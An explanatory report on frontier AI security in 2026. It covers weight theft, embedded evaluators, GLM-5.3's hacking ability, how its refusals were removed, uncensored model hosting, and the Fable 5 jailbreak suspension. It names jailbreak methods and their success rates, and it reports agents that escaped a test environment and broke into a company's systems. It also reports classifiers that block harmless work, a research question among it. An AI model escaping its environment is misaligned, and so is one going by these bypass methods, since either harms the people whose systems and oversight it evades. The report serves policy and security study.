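| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their routine operations |
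| 5 | The most capable state institutions in their top-priority operations |

Level 2 mostly means doing ordinary security well, such as keeping weights off personal devices and hiring outsiders to look for weaknesses. It doesn't protect against employees, who are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At level 3, fewer people can access the weights, and only through software that makes copying them difficult.

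Level 4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system. These limits rely on weights being much larger than text. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware releases at most one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token.

Outsiders can't easily tell how secure the leading companies are. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the theft of know-how such as training techniques. It states only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices close to those at the lower levels. Even if they all are, those levels are not meant to stop a determined intelligence agency.

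RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Such leaks don't necessarily involve break-ins, but a lack of public reports of break-ins would be weak evidence that none have happened. The most sophisticated intruders often go unnoticed for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed knew of attacks by well-resourced states and said the vast majority had never become public.

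### Giving outsiders access

A developer can also let selected outsiders see more of a closed model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts will miss problems they could find by computing gradients, examining activations or fine-tuning the model. It says auditors also need documents about how the developer built and tested the model. A later comparison of fine-tuning with prompt attacks by Che and colleagues, which Casper helped write, supports the claim that prompts alone miss problems.

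Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds reasons that are more about timing and circumstances. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using it internally for months. Some risks also depend on how well the company monitors the model, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. And a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently.

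In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates. Testers who can only send prompts to an early version still do not have white-box access.

Companies worry about giving outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. More access can also increase the risk of theft. RAND advises reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, and its list of ways to steal them includes access that the company itself has approved.

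Casper and colleagues thought that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep these risks small. For example, an auditor might work in the company's offices or run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights. The arrangements of 2026 rely heavily on auditors working in company offices.

### The arrangements of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment.

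Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees now work in its offices, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions. It also wants evaluators to be independent, which means not owning shares in the company they assess.

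In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that its staff could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it shows.

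OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

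Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed public terms for partial access to closed models. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from training and testing, and some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce accepts no fee.

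Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. The restriction on internal-only models is serious, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks may arise before release. If Transluce finds a problem in one of these models, the committee will learn of it but the public may not.

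Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Even employee-level access doesn't necessarily include the weights, because a company with good security lets very few of its employees handle them directly. Transluce's published terms cover models, reasoning, transcripts and documents, but do not mention weights, activations or fine-tuning. An assessor with those terms can learn much more than a customer can about how OpenAI tests its models, but may still be unable to run the white-box tests that Casper and colleagues had in mind.

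## GLM-5.3 and the trade in models without safeguards

Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and examine its internals, whereas outside assessors have to negotiate for that access to a closed model. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models on a test of finding software flaws. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced the model on August 14 and withheld the weights for two weeks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions were online within days of the weights' release.

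### The two-week delay

Z.ai said it needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that a few security partners would get access first, under controlled conditions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

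The company said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train the model to refuse malicious tasks, and limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy, so time spent on the other three protections does not make the open release safer.

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much the model also improved at exploiting vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, which tests that skill, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for the previous model, GLM-5.2.

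Both models have the same base, so the whole improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, but a test of GLM-5.2 in July could not have shown how dangerous those weights might become if skilled developers trained them further. OpenAI's researchers had tried to estimate this for gpt-oss before releasing it. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training operation, but the jump suggests that further training can greatly improve a released model.

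### Finding flaws and exploiting them

GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws in programs than at writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner would not allow, such as run the attacker's commands. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that has no cybersecurity safeguards and that only vetted organizations can use.

Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had published an assessment on September 17. The table combines these results. The details of the Anthropic and CAISI tests come from Vonk.

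| Test | Tested by | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find a flaw and confirm it | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: exploit known browser flaws | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 12% (50 of 410 attempts) | Mythos Preview: 14% (56 of 410) |
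| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |

The same model gets 12% and 61.1% on the same benchmark because the testers counted different things. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code to running any command. A model that reached 8 of the 16 milestones for every flaw would score 50% with partial credit and 0% if only complete exploits counted.

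In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of them on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the result as a sign that the alarm over open models might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading in August, before Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could complete exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had 50 successes and Mythos Preview had 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

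A model passes CyberGym by triggering an error in a program, and most errors are of no use to an attacker. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that in the paper introducing the benchmark, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed zero-days, flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about. GLM-5.3 nearly ties Mythos 5 on CyberGym but trails it by 24 points on ExploitBench, which is therefore the better guide to how the two compare in an attack. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. Four more hours added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5.

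Anthropic's researchers also used the model as an attacker might. One of them had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

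Longer attacks are harder, and GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 multi-stage attacks simulated by the security company Irregular, each at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

### What remained of the refusals

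Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". The model refuses direct requests to attack a critical system, so they tried three ways around this in a simulated scenario, running each variant 50 times. A false cover story worked in 64% of runs, and writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92%. After abliteration, the model complied in every run.

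They add that these attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Only the cover story could be tested in the same way on Claude, since Anthropic's interface does not let customers write the model's reasoning or change its weights. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Claude's own refusals would hold up if its weights leaked.

On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the edited model still refused 2% to 12%, down from more than 90% before the edit. This is compatible with its complying every time in 50 runs, because a model that refuses 2% of the time has a 36% chance of doing so. The edited model's score on science questions did not drop.

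The edit took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need 600 hours and $1,200. Both costs are far above the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a model with 70 billion parameters, but GLM-5.3 is more than ten times as large. The lower estimate for an experienced team also suggests that much of the $4,400 was spent on trial and error.

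Many attackers would not need the edit. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the previous model, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused when given ten exploit development tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. Kimi K3 didn't refuse such work either. Security professionals write exploits to test their own systems, so a developer that trained a model to refuse all such tasks would lose honest customers.

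### The lag behind closed models

CAISI estimates how long open models take to match the best closed models. It combines several benchmarks into one ability score for each model, finds a closed model with a score similar to the open model's, and compares their release dates. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher solves it about 71% of the time (odds of 10 to 4).

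GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed these models by about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar result using the institute's own tests. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. The institute warned that these results did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

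GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit tests less than five months after Anthropic announced that model. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the best US models. The research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Different benchmarks probably explain much of the disagreement, and either figure is short compared with the time many organizations take to replace old software.

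The lag may matter less to an attacker than it seems to. CAISI tested the US models with the safeguards around them switched off, but ordinary customers cannot buy them that way. An attacker would be choosing between GLM-5.3 without refusals and a closed model with refusals, filters and logs, and GLM-5.3 could well be the more useful of the two now.

### Memory, rented machines and subscriptions

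A model's weights are of little use without a machine that can hold them. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion.

| Bits per parameter | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 640 GB |
| 8 | 753 GB | 320 GB |
| 4 | 377 GB | 160 GB |

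Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, which makes it less precise, but the loss can be small. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, apparently as Z.ai does for its own customers, and still reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to compute each token. This saves much of the arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

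Eight Nvidia H200s, graphics processors made for data centers, have 1,128 GB of memory in total, or 141 GB each. That is enough to run GLM-5.3 at 8 bits but not at 16. Even at 4 bits, Flash's weights alone would fill five consumer cards with 32 GB each. So neither model runs on an ordinary laptop, and teenagers with gaming computers are not the main concern.

Renting processors is much cheaper than buying them. Anthropic's figures for the abliteration work out to $2 per processor hour. At that rate, eight processors cost $16 an hour, or $384 a day. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes the threat as an attacker running the model on eight H200s "in a warehouse somewhere", where no AI company can see what the model is doing.

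Customers of a hosted service don't need their own hardware to run the model. The operator loads the model once and splits the cost of the machines among many customers. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3. Others can host a modified copy in the same way, so customers can use a model with its refusals removed without having to download, edit or run it themselves.

In *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, Mills (2026) reports that a startup began selling AI models without safeguards in September 2026, including a modified version of GLM-5.3, with plans from $20 a month. Mills writes that the company's models have produced code to steal saved passwords and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, but does not say whether anyone checked that the instructions were correct. Mills also writes that independent testers showed the service removing safeguards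 in under ten minutes, but the test described in the article, by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice, took place in May, before the service opened.

Subscribers get a model on which the white-box work has already been done, and they have only black-box access to it, like customers of a closed service. The operator can also see and record what they do, and this company advertises audit logs as a feature for businesses. Logging suits a security team with permission to attack its employer's network better than it suits a criminal. Saxe expects a black market in hosted open models, similar to the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords, to serve people who don't want to be logged or to run their own hardware.

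### What Hugging Face hosts

Most people who want a modified model get it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. This is a count of uploads, not of downloads or users, and one model can appear many times in different sizes and formats. People use uncensored models for fiction, sex and argument as well as crime.

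Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October, the company took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, who asks users to accept conditions first and claims that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. It also left up models that other uploaders advertise for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one.

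The policy depends on what a model is designed for, but an abliterated model's purpose is mostly determined by its label, since the same edit produces the same file whether the uploader calls it a hacking tool or a research aid. A stricter rule against removing refusals would be easier to apply, but it would also prohibit models modified to study how refusal works or to answer harmless questions they would otherwise decline.

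Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who calls refusals "censorship" and develops a tool for removing them, told Stokel-Walker that the edit only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 paper established the method, is "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do the edit themselves but thinks offering the results to everyone is a different matter. Woodward seems right, because the $1,200 and the expertise are trivial for an organized group but would deter many people who could download an edited model.

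### Evidence of harm

There is much less public evidence of harm from these models than of what they can do. Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers are not hypothetical, but supports this with Anthropic's laboratory results. Mills describes test outputs. Neither identifies an attack carried out with a modified GLM model.

The closest thing to such evidence is talk among criminals. In June, shortly after GLM-5.2 came out and before GLM-5.3 did, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* also cites screenshots in which forum users described getting past its restrictions. But Baker added that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in real use was not very good, and that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI at scale.

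The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with an AI company, and a victim who finds malicious code usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Saxe's examples of AI-assisted hacking include two reports by Anthropic, which could investigate because the attackers used its service. Public records will therefore tend to overstate the share of attacks that involve closed models.

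In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze a real intrusion. OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the company's systems, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that this failed because such an analysis requires submitting large amounts of real attack data. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the commercial models refused and that the company turned to GLM-5.2.

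### For and against releasing the weights

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The main argument for this is that, as UK AISI points out, a developer can't take back weights it has published.

Delay is useful even if open models will eventually catch up. Anthropic says that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. If maintainers fix a flaw in that time, attackers cannot use GLM-5.3 to exploit it on an updated machine. Z.ai gave its partners much less time, only two weeks, but defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months.

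Z.ai replies that a few closed providers should not decide who gets advanced tools for defense. Volunteers who maintain open-source software and small security teams are unlikely to be among the first admitted to a program that vets its users. The company has promised to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to its model. UK AISI, despite its concerns, lists advantages of open weights for any user: the data stay private, the provider can't change or retire the model, and researchers can study its internals. Running costs can also be lower. One long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

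Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence for this side. A team responding to an attack can't wait for a provider to decide whether its requests are legitimate. Boudier advises companies to have an open model running before they need it. Closed providers could partly solve this problem by approving security teams in advance, but those teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

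The companies in the dispute all have a commercial interest in it. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Anthropic's products and that Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. OpenAI has the same interest as Anthropic, while Z.ai benefits from wide use of its models and Hugging Face from hosting them. This is a reason to rely more on CAISI and the British institute, whose results broadly support both Anthropic's concern about exploit development and Z.ai's claim to have built a strong model.

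Saxe accepts that GLM-5.2 helps attackers a great deal but still concludes that governments and companies should concentrate on getting the best AI, including closed models, to defenders, even if some attackers get it too. Saxe argues that defenders have so far fixed AI-discovered flaws much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. If that continues, wide access helps defenders more than attackers. This argument is less reassuring for a hospital or water company that runs old software and has nobody to install the fixes.

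The defensive argument also supports open weights, but it only partly supports publishing copies with the refusals removed. CAISI's tests suggest that a security team can do a good deal of exploit work with GLM-5.2 while its refusals are intact. A team that does run into refusals can remove them from its own copy, at a price most companies could afford, without sharing the edited model.

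## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, a closed model, for every customer in the world within five hours of a government order, something Z.ai cannot do with GLM-5.3. The order followed a report of a jailbreak that worked through prompts alone, without access to the weights.

### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered this class of model so disruptive that only a handful of organizations could use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch.

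Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic an export-control order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

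Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had allowed 90 minutes.

On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

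### Conflicting accounts

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's side on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model. Sacks wrote that "Dario refused" and argued that dismissing the jailbreak as minor was inconsistent with Anthropic's identity as a safety company. The government did not publish its evidence.

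According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order gave no details of the security concern and was backed only by verbal evidence of a "narrow" jailbreak. Fortune's source said Anthropic had received no earlier warning of a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Amodei had already refused a request to act.

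Amazon revealed the least. A spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on potential security risks. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 at the government's request. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, having committed $13 billion, but also competes with it for business customers, so the suspension could both hurt and help Amazon financially. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic's account of the order mentions only Amazon's report.

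Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe AI models. It objected that this order did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models to measure how much the bypass helped an attacker. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested (at least eight), including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5 and involved only routine defensive work.

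Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparison, because people who had downloaded it could keep using it throughout the suspension. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore denied attackers very little of what Amazon's report described.

But Anthropic's comparison covers only the results in that report. Suppose a bypass works on any request to find a vulnerability, and researchers test it on five easy vulnerabilities. If weaker models find all five, the measured gain is zero, even though the bypass might also let the stronger model find vulnerabilities that weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique gave access to just one kind of borderline behavior, but outsiders would need to try it on harder targets to confirm this. The phrase "routine defensive work" also fits finding vulnerabilities better than writing an exploit, which Anthropic classes as high-risk.

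The suspension looks disproportionate on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from the company whose product was suspended, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The order was also poorly matched to the danger, because it would have let Americans keep using the bypass and in practice took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who did not need a jailbreak.

### The new classifier and its false alarms

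During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the responses that get through to contain too little detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique and is little indication of how the classifier would handle a new one. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

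The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic accepts some of these false alarms on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls this range of requests the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 1, and 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. If it blocks everything above 0.8, it might block 90 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Lowering the limit to 0.4 might block 99 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. The wider margin catches nine more harmful requests but blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 500 for each additional harmful request caught.

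Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. In a later post on these safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
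| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

These rules also affect people who study jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that when its writer used Fable 5 to look for papers on jailbreaks, a classifier blocked the question and the service switched to Opus 4.8.

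Moonshot can't do any of this for downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7. It also has no records of how people use them, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

Customers can also lose access to a centrally controlled model. The British member of Parliament Al Carns pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were already using Fable 5 when it was suspended. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that infrastructure controlled by others can be unplugged. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have this problem.

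### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier is meant to block only as a precaution, such as help finding a vulnerability that other models can find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, such as writing one type of exploit. A universal jailbreak uses one technique to unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

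The difference between a narrow and a universal jailbreak matters because a serious cyberattack usually takes several steps. Someone with a narrow jailbreak for writing exploits still needs another way to break into the network, avoid detection and copy the data. A universal jailbreak could help with all of these steps.

CNAS uses "universal" for techniques that work across unrelated subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic would call a technique universal if it unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, even if it unlocked nothing in biology. CNAS's proposed scale would place that technique between one that works on a single prompt and one that works across several subjects.

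According to Anthropic, testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing the Fable 5 model card, says the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked only on a limited range of requests. In April, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

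Fable 5's safeguards held in a later independent test. On July 29, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards also held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they would do, so developers still need a way to decide which ones are urgent.

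### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, numbered from CJS-0, for a jailbreak of no severity, up to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

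The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a human expert, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets and types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
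- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0.

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponization. For instance, it might produce work that impresses expert hackers but require great skill at manipulating language models.

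The scorer adds the four numbers and converts the total into a level. The scorer can raise that level but not lower it, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix or a single output is dangerous enough to call for a response by itself. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to record events. The flaw let attackers run their own commands on other people's machines. According to the security company Rapid7, the first fix was released on December 10, 2021, and the flaw was rated 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws.

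If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique worked only on this flaw, its breadth would have been 0, which would have lowered the total. But the scorer could still have raised the level, because the draft lists a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

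If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works on the first try, although the model has done the same thing in both cases. Unpatched machines are still as vulnerable as ever, and Log4Shell is still rated 10 because CVSS rates the flaw itself, not what an attacker gains from another way of finding it.

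### A rising baseline

A jailbreak's uplift falls whenever attackers get better tools elsewhere. Suppose a jailbroken closed model can complete 60 of 100 attack tasks, and the best other tool available can complete 20. The uplift is the difference, 40 tasks. If a developer then releases an open-weight model that can complete 50, the uplift falls to 10, although the closed model and its jailbreak have not changed. The jailbreak's measured severity has fallen even though the overall danger has grown, because an attacker without the jailbreak can now complete 50 tasks instead of 20.

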